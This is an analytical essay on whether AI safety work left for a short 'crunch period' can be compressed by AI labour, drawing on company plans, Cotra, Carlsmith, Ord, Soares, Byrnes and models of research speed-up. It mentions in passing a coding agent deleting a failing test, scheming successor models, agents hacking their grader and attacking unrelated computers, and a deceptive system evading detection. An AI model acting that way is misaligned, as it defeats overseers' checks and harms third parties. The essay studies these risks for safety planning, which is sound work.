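# Can postponed AI safety work be compressed into a short period before transformative AI?

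## The plan to do safety work late, with AI doing much of it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on the systems as well as the security, laws and institutions around them. Much of the research is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so it can report success has an alignment problem, even if it writes code well. Such failures would matter far more in transformative AI, which is AI that could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system that could do the work of most scientists and engineers would probably qualify.

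Nobody yet knows how to align a system like that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Yet the leading companies expect AI to take over most of their research within a few years, and are counting on that AI to do much of the missing safety work.

The plan is to do safety work in the crunch period, when AI can do much of AI research but humans can still correct its course. A company is in this period if its agents design and run most of its experiments but its staff can still stop a training run. Deferred safety work is work that people could start now but leave for that period. For instance, OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will find one soon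 without help from more powerful AI. Waiting for that help before working on a theory would be deferral.

Deferral makes sense only if more or faster labour can do in months what would otherwise take years. Anthropic gives a small example in its safety roadmap. The company had run a bounty programme to test its classifiers, the programs that screen its models' inputs and outputs. It then ran an automated system on the same eight questions against three generations of classifier. The system equalled or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

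Testing of this kind is largely parallel work, which many workers can divide up and do at once. Serial work has steps that must follow one another, so extra workers do not shorten it. For example, researchers who want to learn whether a model's good behaviour lasts through a further round of training have to wait for the round to finish, however many of them there are. Deferring safety work is therefore partly a bet that most of it is parallel.

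### The plan in steps

The plan begins with AI taking over AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed about this shift. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. By November, agents at OpenAI did 5.7 workdays of work for every human workday. People still set the broad research directions and decide whether to deploy a model.

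These are the companies' own counts, each in its own units, and they measure agent effort rather than progress. Observers also disagree about where the trend leads. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some who see full automation coming and others who see a mundane extension of older tools. Still, on the definition above, the leading companies appear to be near the start of the crunch period, if not already in it.

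Next, a company moves much of this new labour from capabilities work, which makes models more able, to safety work. The agents then help to align their own successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes this last step as a chain. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning the more capable Agent N+1. Their research ends in a safety assessment, an overall judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely the new model is to be safe. Here, the assessment is a probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (roughly, secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). Agent N+1 then does the same for Agent N+2, and humans hand over a larger share of the research at each step.

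The chain works only if Agent 0 is not scheming and each step is small enough for the current agent to align the next one. Small risks also compound along the chain. If, for illustration, each new agent has a 98% chance of being safe given that the one before it was, the chance that the whole chain is safe after ten generations is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%.

### What the companies have written

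OpenAI states the plan most openly. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) put an automated AI researcher first among the company's three goals. On alignment, they write, "we believe we will need AIs to iterate alongside us". Three months later, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its interim goal of a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It expects the full automated researcher by March 2028 and reasons that such a system can also do alignment research. Pachocki adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but has not prioritized this because automated research, including alignment research, seems more urgent.

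However, the company does not yet know a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and it does not assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that AI will keep improving past the human level and human overseers will fall behind, so AI must eventually perform "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety" if safety is to keep up. However, they distinguish their approach from OpenAI's because they treat automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as the main aim. They favour methods that developers can apply quickly to today's models, since powerful systems might arrive by 2030, and they openly leave the novel risks of superintelligence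 for later.

By 2026 DeepMind had shifted its safety work further towards current models. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that their team used to avoid alignment work on current Gemini models because they seemed a poor guide to future dangers. The team now does this work, partly because Gemini models of the near future might drive AI research. In terms of the chain, it is trying to align Agent 0. DeepMind still expects AI to do most of the safety work eventually, but it does not want to defer this part.

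There is less evidence for Anthropic, and it consists more of experiments than of declarations. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that models already help develop their successors and examines whether they can similarly help alignment researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported early signs that AI could soon take over alignment post-training in practice. This is the later stage of training, in which developers shape a model's conduct. Anthropic had not tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

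### Cotra's twelve months and Carlsmith's two loops

Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, described the crunch period in a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Her account starts with clear evidence that AI has automated all or nearly all AI research at a leading company. Progress that one might have expected to take ten years or more could then take a year or two, or even six months. She thinks that, by default, the world might have about twelve months between that point and AI far beyond human ability.

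Early in those months, the systems may be very useful but not yet very dangerous. Cotra wants society to shift as much of their labour as possible from further AI research to protective work. Aligning the next generation of AIs matters most, since their other work is worth little if people cannot rely on them. She would also have the systems patch software before attackers find the flaws, speed up defences against new diseases, and help rival groups find acceptable compromises.

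She says the plan could fail if AI went from ordinary to superhuman ability within days or weeks, because people might not notice in time. It could also fail if the abilities arrived in an unlucky order, with AIs that are excellent at making AI more efficient but poor at everything else. Even then, she thinks much of safety research is similar enough to ordinary machine-learning research to benefit, and that AIs good at AI research could help fill the gaps in their own skills. She is less confident about moral philosophy and policy design.

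Cotra says nobody should hold everything back for the crunch period, and that people should specialise now in the tasks that will be hardest for AI during that period, such as building physical stockpiles. She would also much prefer the transition to take ten or twenty years rather than one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the strategy a more general form in his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. The phrase covers any strategy that relies heavily on future AI labour to deal with alignment and does not require humans to make radical progress on it first. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI labour produces more capable AI, which then provides better labour. In the safety loop, developers put the AI labour they can safely use towards widening the range of capability they can handle, judging risks, and improving their ability to hold back AI development. They can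 then safely use stronger AI for the next round. The safety loop has to move faster than the capability loop or restrain it.

Carlsmith argues for trying to use AI labour on alignment because he thinks the alternative is worse. If machines drive capability research while alignment research still moves at human speed, capabilities will outpace alignment unless there is a long and deliberate slowdown, which he doubts the world will manage. As Carlsmith understands their view, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, think instead that AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment. They also think people may need to enhance their own abilities to make that progress, with a long global pause in the meantime.

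Much depends on what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", a band of capability in which AIs could radically improve safety but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. The band may not exist, because AIs capable enough to help that much may already be capable enough to take over. AI may also pass through it too quickly for anyone to use it, or developers may fail to get useful work out of the systems. Carlsmith argues that if the world can tolerate only a limited amount of slowing, slowing down inside the sweet spot is more useful than slowing down earlier, because strong AI labour is available to use the extra time. But he adds that early restraint may make later restraint easier, and that people who race towards danger while promising to slow down at the end are hard to believe.

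Cotra, Carlsmith and Pachocki all recommend pacing alongside compression, meaning that capability gains are deliberately slowed so that safety work has time to keep up. Cotra hopes for a slowdown on the brink of transformative AI, and Carlsmith considers restraint extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds. Pachocki wants to steer automated research towards safety and to coordinate a slowdown as needed. Doing the safety work in a crunch period without a slowdown would be harder than what they propose.

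### What kinds of work there are to postpone

Some kinds of safety work would suffer much more than others from being left late. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on particular models.

Empirical research means designing and running experiments, for example to find which training methods raise a model's score on an alignment test. It requires largely the same skills as capability research, so Cotton-Barratt expects AI to acquire them anyway and sees little reason to speed that up. This makes empirical research the natural candidate for deferral. He counts deciding what the test should measure as conceptual research, along with the broader effort to understand what alignment is and how to achieve it. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress to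 train a system on. Success there would also matter most. He thinks that if AI could do conceptual research well, the alignment problem would be more or less solved, since the same AI could prepare the rest.

Direct work is engineering that makes a given model more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Anthropic's automated post-training is an example. Cotton-Barratt points out that developers could know how to build an aligned system before they know how to measure alignment accurately. In that situation, many agents optimizing for the best available measure could leave a model worse than the developers' best guess would have. So the experiments that AI can do soonest depend on conceptual judgements that it may learn to make late. A company that deferred both the experiments and the conceptual work would have plenty of labour at the start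 of the crunch period but would lack good targets for it.

His scheme covers only alignment. Safety also needs security, institutions and law, where much of the delay has causes other than a shortage of thought. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, after its first discussions, it was sceptical that isolated computer networks would be a feasible security measure within one or two years, by which time powerful AI may have arrived. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) illustrates the general point with elections, which no amount of intelligence can bring forward from the date a constitution sets. Pachocki wants widely mandated safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Those need legislation and negotiation, and although AI could draft a treaty in an afternoon, getting rival governments to sign it would be harder. Shah and colleagues leave governance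 out of their technical plan, though they call it at least as important.

### What the evidence has to settle

The plan depends on the answers to three questions. The first is whether more labour can speed up the work. OpenAI itself expects that as agents take over more of its research, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. It also expects that limited computing power may slow the work.

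People may not be able to trust the results of this work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* treats fully automated alignment research as close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does the research would be humans' last piece of alignment work, and that AI would already be either aligned or not when they step back. This objection is weaker against the companies' stated plans, which keep people involved, but it grows stronger with each check that people stop making or can no longer make well.

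Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because the companies assign little or none of their AI labour to safety, and she considers this more likely than alignment proving too hard. The companies have not said what fraction of that labour would go to safety, and competition will push them to spend it on capabilities. She can imagine a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very able researchers putting the equivalent of 100 on safety.

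## Arguments for working early and for working late

People were arguing about when to do safety work long before AI could do any of it. The case for waiting is that later researchers will have a clearer view of the danger, real systems to experiment on, and much cheaper labour. The case for starting now is that some work takes years no matter who does it, and that the last months before transformative AI may be a bad time to think. The strength of each case depends on the kind of safety work.

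### Ord's case for waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord set out four main considerations for when to work on risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought much of that risk lay decades ahead. In a survey of 174 experts at the time, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040.

Ord argued that people's nearsightedness about time favours late work, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help against it. Someone who spent a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer might find out afterwards that regulation had mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same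 research done later.

His other three considerations favour early work, though mostly not early research. Course setting means working out which direction to take and switching to it, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as those from a degree or better management, and gains made early can be used for longer. Growth means using labour now to have more of it later, for instance by investing money or recruiting. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of later work. So in 2014 he advised people to build up the field and choose its direction first, and to leave most direct research for later. He made an exception for research that would attract academics to a risk or show whether it was credible.

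This case for waiting has weakened over time. Nearsightedness matters less as transformative AI gets closer, and researchers in December 2026 can experiment on systems that may be only a few generations short of it. Delaying a project from 2026 to 2028 will still let researchers see the problem more clearly, but they will gain much less than they would have by delaying it in 2014. Growth also has less time to compound, since a student who starts a doctorate now may finish it after the crunch period.

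Nearsightedness still matters for work that depends on the details of a system nobody has built, such as auditing its training data. It matters much less for general-purpose resources like money and political influence, as Ord himself argued, because people can apply them to whatever the last steps turn out to be. The same is probably true of computer security, since thieves will want to steal a powerful model whatever its design.

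Ord returned to the question of timing in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His median date for transformative AI was now 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He put the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results would keep roughly 80% of its expected value. He therefore thinks people in the field undervalue slow work such as foundational research. But he also wants governments to hedge against early arrival, and points out that direct safety work may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it than will be later. Five-year projects look much worse if OpenAI's schedule for automating research holds.

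### Working to an unknown deadline

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord that uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to do more direct research early. If AI comes soon, only the people already working on safety can help, whereas many more will have time to contribute if it comes late. Less total work will be done if AI comes soon, so each extra piece of work should matter more in that case.

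He turned this into a simple model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumed, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline. Let S be the problem of making AI safe if it arrives within 20 years, and L the same problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years out. The relative value of a little extra work on each is

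v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant work done today will prove to be (Ord's nearsightedness), and r is the total effort the problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. So they thought early arrival much less likely, but expected the late problem to receive ten times the effort, and the product is about 3.3. Extra work on the early scenario was worth roughly three times as much.

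That model ignores growth. In a second one, he assumed that work attracts more work, so raising the total effort so far by 1% also raises all future totals by 1%. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was three times as much for the late problem, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the late scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of the early scenario. His caution was justified, because the first model gives about 0.1 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and about 150 with the highest.

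His early scenario runs until 2035, and the leading companies now expect extremely capable systems well before then. If they are right, people who prepared only for the scenario that seemed likelier in 2015 prepared for the wrong one. The same reasoning applies to the crunch period, since nobody knows when it will end or how long it will last, and deferred work gets done only if the period is long enough. This is a reason to do some of every kind of safety work early, though it does not show which kind to start with.

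### Cheap labour later

Diminishing returns can also be a reason to wait. *Which questions can't we punt*, another Forethought essay, starts from the prospect that AI will multiply capacity for AI strategy research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption, if a question will receive a hundred times as much work, an extra hour spent on it today is worth about a hundredth as much. The essay therefore recommends postponing questions that people will not need to answer before then, including much of the work on aligning superintelligence and the question of how to divide up galaxies. It recommends working now on the dangers of early systems, on better concepts, and on questions that may need a lot of serial time.

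A reader objected that nobody can be sure the extra labour will come in time. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than a hundred times as much work on a question, and a 50% chance that it will add almost nothing, work on that question today loses about half its value. If the chance of the extra work is 90%, it loses about nine-tenths. With logarithmic returns, people should still do half as much work on the question in the 50% case, and a tenth as much in the 90% case, as on an equally important question that AI will not take over. One of the essay's authors replied that the chance must exceed 90% for some questions. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that there would be far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. The reader still found 90% hard to reach, because outsiders might not have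 access to the best AI tools, people might need the ideas early enough to spread them, and AI might become good at engineering well before it became good at philosophy.

The objection seems right that future AI help makes present work less valuable, but the reduction should differ by type of work. It should be large for experiments and smaller for conceptual research, which AI may learn to do well only later. Another reader pointed out that the essay deals with strategy, which is almost pure thought. Monitoring for new diseases requires equipment and staff, which an abundance of AI thinking would not provide.

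### When the models are worth studying

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive makes a different argument for late work. Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down now, but thinks a slowdown made little sense when people called for one in 2023, because it was unclear how to use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time for alignment.

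There is good evidence that some experiments require more capable models. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei cites this as one of two developments that changed his mind. Nobody could have studied such behaviour in a model too weak to produce it. A much older example is from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A commenter on *A Note About Differential Technological Development*, an essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, wrote that people can mostly interpret the visual features learned by a large image-recognition network but not those of a small one trained on handwritten digits. If so, better models can make even the basic science easier.

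However, people could have used extra time in 2023 for other work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that year in *We're Not Ready* that sufficient protection would require huge advances in several areas, including information security, and that these could take years. A company can start hardening its networks before it has a dangerous model. Legislators can also start early, and Amodei himself values more time for public deliberation, which people could have used in 2023 too. It is harder to say whether theorists would have used the time well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and worked mainly on theory and toy problems. They did not find a solution, but that does not show how far three more years would have taken them.

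Amodei's argument also supports working now, although it begins as an argument about having waited. If current models are as informative as he thinks, companies should be experimenting on them today rather than waiting for the crunch period. The models of 2028 might be more informative still, but on his account they may already be dangerous, and his case for slowing down is that researchers need time before that point.

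Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. The two men are partly applying different standards. A year or two of experiments could greatly reduce the risk and still leave it far too large for Lifland, who wants people to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI before anyone builds it.

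### Research that needs successive insights

Soares's essay answers safety researchers who also made AI more capable and justified this by arguing that alignment would be easier with a powerful system to study. He imagines one of them conceding that few calendar years will remain by then, but arguing that there will be many more researcher-years because the best minds will turn to the problem once it is close. This is essentially the case for compression without AI labour. Soares replies that the argument works only if alignment needs little serial research.

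He illustrates the point with invented numbers. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that take one person 25 years each. Four people could work on these at the same time, but adding more people would not make any of them faster. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a researcher's work brings it two years closer, the four long pieces can't be finished in time and the project fails, even if that work also completes all 900 person-years of parallel research.

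Soares thinks the serial part is mostly theory and finding the right concepts. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he believes each required someone to spend years alone reworking the foundations. He also thinks fields often grow up around subtly wrong ideas, and that replacing them takes a new generation who learn the techniques while still young enough to see past the ideas. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however important the field has become by then. But he accepts that a very large number of people could study an existing AI's behaviour in parallel, and his rule of thumb is that work is easier to divide among many people the closer it is to observing present systems.

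One reader pointed out that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide among many people, as wartime technology shows. The reply was that alignment has not reached the engineering stage. Once someone has found a framework, a huge number of engineers can help build on it, but nobody yet knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Another reader doubted that alignment needs a complete theory. A practical craft might be good enough for AI at about the human level, which could then help improve the craft for the next system, and this is close to what the companies plan.

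So Soares's argument for conceptual research is strong if safety depends on a deep theory, but much weaker if a series of good-enough techniques would suffice. It gives little reason to run experiments on existing models early, except those that must be done in sequence.

His figure of 25 years is also for human researchers. Faster workers might shorten a chain of insights, even though extra workers cannot. An AI that could do each step 25 times as fast as a person would finish in a year, provided that it could do all the steps and did not have to wait for something slower, such as a training run. AI might also avoid the problem of generations, because a new model has no reputation staked on the old ideas, although it is trained on a literature full of them.

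### Knowing more but having less time

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that people who work late will be better placed overall. In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) uses "endgame safety" to mean all the safety work left until the last moments before, or even after, people are handling AI that could get irreversibly out of control. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) He accepts that some work has to wait until then, since until a particular line of code exists, nobody can ask what would happen if it had a bug. But he objects to moving resources from present research to the endgame on the grounds that researchers will know more by then.

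Byrnes agrees that researchers working just before transformative AI will know more, but he argues that they will also be in a severe hurry, because someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system if they do not act first. Much of what they need will take time, however much money they have. Conceptual research may take years, and persuading a field to accept its results may take longer still. Byrnes points to evolution and plate tectonics, which won general acceptance only as holdouts died and a new generation replaced them. Complex tools also take time to build and debug. Fast hiring has limits too, because the best candidates run out and the rest need training.

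The objections about hiring and infrastructure have lost much of their force since 2023 because of AI labour, but those about competition and consensus have not. A company can start another thousand copies of a capable agent without recruiting or training anyone, and agents that already write most of a company's code should be able to build tools quickly. If anything, automated research makes the competition worse, because rivals can also use AI labour to go faster.

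Byrnes's best argument is that researchers who find a problem late may be unable to fix it. Suppose they have an early system that reliably deceives people. They may not know how to fix it, or they may apply a patch that merely makes the system better at avoiding detection. Or they may discover that their whole approach to building AI is wrong when it is too late to start again. A company that learned this early could still choose another design, but once one design is close to success, other designs will struggle to catch up.

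This applies even to experiments, the work that seems easiest to defer. Labour may eventually be cheap enough for a company to run every test it wants, but a bad result will be much less useful than it would have been earlier if the company has already committed to a design. The argument is weaker for tests that lead only to small corrections, such as checking whether a filter catches a known attack, because engineers can act on those results at once.

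One reader of Byrnes thought that an earlier endgame might be better. In the reader's example, three companies have the leading models and one of them cares mainly about safety, so about a third of automated research might go to alignment. Two years later there are more companies, few of them interested in safety, and the share has dropped to an eighth. The figures are made up, and the reader admitted that the argument depends on early AI being able to do useful alignment research. Still, the value of waiting depends on who will control the automated research labour as well as how much of it there is.

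### What the arguments leave open

Most of the disagreement is about quantities that nobody in these debates measured. Ord and Soares both treat serial work as a reason to start early, but their figures for how long it takes differ by a factor of more than ten. Ord was less certain about serial work than about his other factors, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. Soares chose 25 years for his illustration and called that optimistic.

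This kind of reasoning can show that experiments on existing models are easier to divide up than theory, or that networks take time to secure, but not how many of the remaining steps in alignment have to be done in sequence or how much AI would shorten each one. If those steps take two years in total, a company could start quite late and still finish, but if they take 25 years and AI cannot shorten them, the work should have started in 2003 to be ready for transformative AI in 2028.

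## How far more labour can shorten research: formal models

Simple models can show how much depends on each of these missing quantities, though they cannot supply the quantities themselves. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 100 researchers working at today's speed would need ten years, or 1,000 person-years, to finish the alignment research that transformative AI requires. One can then calculate what AI labour would have to achieve for the same research to take one year.

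### The part that does not speed up

Some of the ten years will go on steps that AI labour cannot accelerate, such as waiting for a training run or for an auditor's decision. Let s be the share of the original schedule that these steps take up, and suppose AI makes everything else S times as fast. The new schedule is then s + (1 − s)/S of the old one, so the total speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/S)

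This is Amdahl's law, and it means that the speed-up stays below 1/s however large S becomes. The law was originally about computers. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) quotes Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument that the sequential overhead in parallel computing would put an upper limit on throughput.

If s is 10% and the rest goes 50 times faster, the ten years shrink to about 14 months, with 12 for the fixed steps and about 2 for everything else. An infinitely fast AI would save only those 2 months, while halving s to 5% would save about 6. Once AI is fast, removing slow steps therefore helps more than making AI faster. Finishing in six months with the same AI would require reducing s to about 3%. The possible speedup is much smaller in fields where AI can help with less of the work. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies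 the formula to science in general and calculates that speeding up 40% of the work by a factor of 90 makes the whole job only about 1.65 times as fast.

The share s is a share of calendar time, which can differ greatly from a share of the labour. In Soares's example from *A note about differential technological development*, the serial tenth of the labour determines how long the whole project takes, so hiring more people would not shorten it.

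Anthropic has run into this kind of limit. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review became a new bottleneck. The company has since added an automated reviewer, which can shift the bottleneck elsewhere. Automating review is less attractive in safety work, where the slow human check may be the reason for trusting the result. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper on automated alignment research, argues that the main barriers are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It therefore rejects the forecast that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, better models will do little to reduce s.

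Amdahl's law may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes a fixed list of steps. Researchers can sometimes do more of the work that has become faster and less of the rest, for instance by running twenty rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code to estimate how much researchers can substitute in this way. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double a researcher's output, and researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, so he rules out fixed proportions.

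Kwa's simplest alternative multiplies the two inputs, each raised to the power of its share of time. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output. His central estimate is about 2.5 times, since some of the new code is wordier or less useful than the old. If most of the new code is padding, the evidence against fixed proportions is also weaker. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* also treats the strength of bottlenecks as separate from the share of tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. That strength could be quite different for alignment than for Anthropic's research as a whole, because running twenty rough experiments is a poor substitute for knowing what an alignment test should measure.

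### More workers

Amdahl's law takes the factor S as given. To get from a number of workers to a speed, growth economists often use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of knowledge or technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is their productivity, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among people working at the same time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that λ is at most 1 in this model because of a "stepping-on-toes effect", where twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.

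For a fixed number of researchers, the equation gives the time T that they need to raise knowledge from A₀ to A₁:

T = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (β × δ × L^λ)

Harder ideas make the whole job longer, but labour enters the model only as L^λ, so finishing k times sooner takes k^(1/λ) times as much labour, whatever the value of β. Compressing the ten-year programme into one year would require the following increases in labour.

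| λ | Labour needed, relative to 100 researchers | Researchers for one year | Total labour, relative to the ten-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5 times | about 520 | 0.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 | the same |
| 0.75 | 22 times | about 2,150 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 | 10 times |

Almost no employer could supply the labour in the last row with human staff. AI might make it affordable, which is much of the appeal of deferring safety work.

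Published values of λ cover nearly this whole range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, an assumption taken from earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets no value but caps λ at 1, treating lower values as a penalty for working in parallel. Estimates from AI research are higher. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01.

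A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6, so each researcher would become more productive as others joined. That is hard to believe, and problems with the data are further reason to doubt it. Ho and Whitfill used published papers as a stand-in for labour, which misses ideas that came from neighbouring fields. As Chan and colleagues point out, computing power was also growing rapidly over the same years, so some of the apparent return to research may have come from hardware. Also, when growth is steady, the data determine only the ratio λ/β. A λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.54 gives the same ratio as the averages above.

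Most of this literature is about whether automated research would make AI progress accelerate, which depends on the ratio. Acceleration requires a ratio above 1, but its value is very uncertain, and the 90% intervals for the three subfields together range from 0.38 to 3.2. How much more labour can compress a fixed body of research depends only on λ. For λ, 0.75 seems a more sensible guess than 1.4, though neither figure was derived from alignment research. Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, suggests that even 0.75 is too high in some cases.

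The equation also gives unrealistic results for very large workforces. Cotra imagined a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 researchers. If all of that labour went to the programme, the programme would have a thousand times as much labour and, at a λ of 0.75, would go 178 times as fast. Ten years of alignment research would then take three weeks, but a single large training run can currently take three months or more.

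Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes a corrected model in which useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, labour or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and recombining it. He gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would allow more testing in parallel and so let more engineers work usefully at once. Tools for coordinating teams of AI agents do the same for research.

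Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces human researchers, since agents can share code, logs and context without years of training. But copies of one model also share its biases. In his example, quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with Einstein and Bohr. According to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. Like a short robot picking apples, the agents could easily find the improvements within their reach but not the harder ones.

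So the number of agents can greatly overstate L. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI that gets cheaper to run without becoming able to do more kinds of task. Because some tasks still need people, the supply of human labour limits the growth rate, however many copies a company can afford. Conceptual alignment research may be one of those tasks during much of the crunch period.

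### Faster workers

At a λ of 0.75, ten times as many researchers would finish the ten-year programme in about 21 months, or 31 if a tenth of the schedule consisted of steps that extra workers cannot shorten. Researchers who did everything ten times as fast would finish in 12 months in either case, as long as those steps were human thinking rather than waiting for computers. This is why Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes "serial labor acceleration", which is like speeding up every employee, from hiring more employees. It treats speeding up employees by a given factor as much more useful than increasing their number by the same factor.

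Waiting for computers is a large part of AI research, however. The Redwood essay guesses that the pace of AI research and development is proportional to

(speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Staff who worked four times as fast would then make research go only about 2.15 times as fast. On the same formula, a tenfold compression with no extra computing power would need staff who were about 66 times as fast. The essay also calls exponents on labour of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and those would require staff who were 27 times and more than 2,000 times as fast. According to the essay, the formula is reliable only for increases below about thirtyfold, so the larger numbers indicate little except that computing power would be limiting research. Theoretical alignment work uses less computing power and should gain more from faster staff, while experiments on large models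 may gain less.

A company can also repeat the loop only a limited number of times. Ord argues that most models of self-improving AI neglect the "generation time", the time needed to get from one system to the next. If training and assessing each new agent in the companies' plan took three months, a twelve-month crunch period would allow four generations, however much labour went into each. Companies could shorten the interval by improving the same model repeatedly in post-training, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

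### Waiting for better tools

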